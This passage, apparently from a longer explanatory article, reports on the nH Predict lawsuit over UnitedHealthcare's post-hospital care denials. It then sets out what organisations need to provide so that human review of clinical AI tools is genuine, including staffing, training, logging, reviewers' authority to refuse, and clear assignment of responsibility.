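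In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over internal documents about the tool's development goals, including whether the company meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and about the work of the company's AI Review Board (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The order also covers how the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care are evaluated, paid and disciplined. It does not require the company to provide the tool's source code or data. To find out whether people really made the decisions, the plaintiffs probably need the staff's targets and instructions more than the code.

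The order also cites a Senate report finding that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company started using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the rise doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed.

No court has yet decided who or what made the denials. UnitedHealth Group denies the main allegations and any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on September 4. It also points out that the court has not certified the case as a class action, which the plaintiffs need in order to represent other customers.

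The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request certification and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. Both dates may move, because the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), from September 1, postponed the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines. The September order also let the company add a defence, which the plaintiffs describe as based on the "filed-rate doctrine". Under this doctrine, courts generally don't award damages that would effectively change a price filed with a regulator.

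### What organisations have to provide

The nH Predict case shows why an organisation can't meet its duty of care just by hiring qualified reviewers. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that human review can leave oversight in name only if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Statutory oversight duties cover some of this for high-risk systems, but a court deciding a negligence claim could ask about it wherever an organisation relies on human review. An organisation could prepare by providing the following and keeping evidence that it did:

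| What reviewers need | What the organisation should do | Evidence that it did |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing and time | Hire enough people for a careful check of each case | Cases per hour, and the catch rate for planted errors at that pace |
| Training | Teach reviewers the tool's known weaknesses | Results on past cases with known outcomes |
| Records | Log the tool's output, what the reviewer saw and what she decided | Logs that an investigator can follow |
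| Authority to refuse | Let reviewers reject or delay an output without penalty | How often they do so, and how managers respond |

Of these, authority is the easiest to grant on paper and take away in practice, so a hospital should not let anyone who benefits from faster decisions set its reviewers' targets.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that people who make high-stakes decisions with AI justify them in their own words. If radiologists had to give reasons only when they overrode the tool, they might override it less often, so a hospital can also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where they agree with it. A short note such as "compared with March scan, no change" would help a radiologist explain her decision to a patient and protect her if a jury later learned that the AI had disagreed.

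Organisations also need to assign responsibility for each stage of a tool's life. Agyei calls for them to make clear who is responsible for buying, testing, monitoring and correcting clinical AI, who investigates incidents, and how patients learn of mistakes and seek redress. The law doesn't require all of this everywhere, but the proposal would help with the problem of proof, because a patient who doesn't know that an AI was involved can't ask whether anyone checked it.

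A hospital may worry that measuring its reviewers will create evidence against it. If it plants errors and finds that tired radiologists miss 40% of them, a patient's lawyer could use that result in court. But a hospital can also be negligent for failing to discover a risk it should have known about, so avoiding the test is not a safe defence. Once it has the result, the hospital has to act by slowing the pace, adding staff or restricting the tool. If it does none of these, the result is proof that it knew its patients were at risk.
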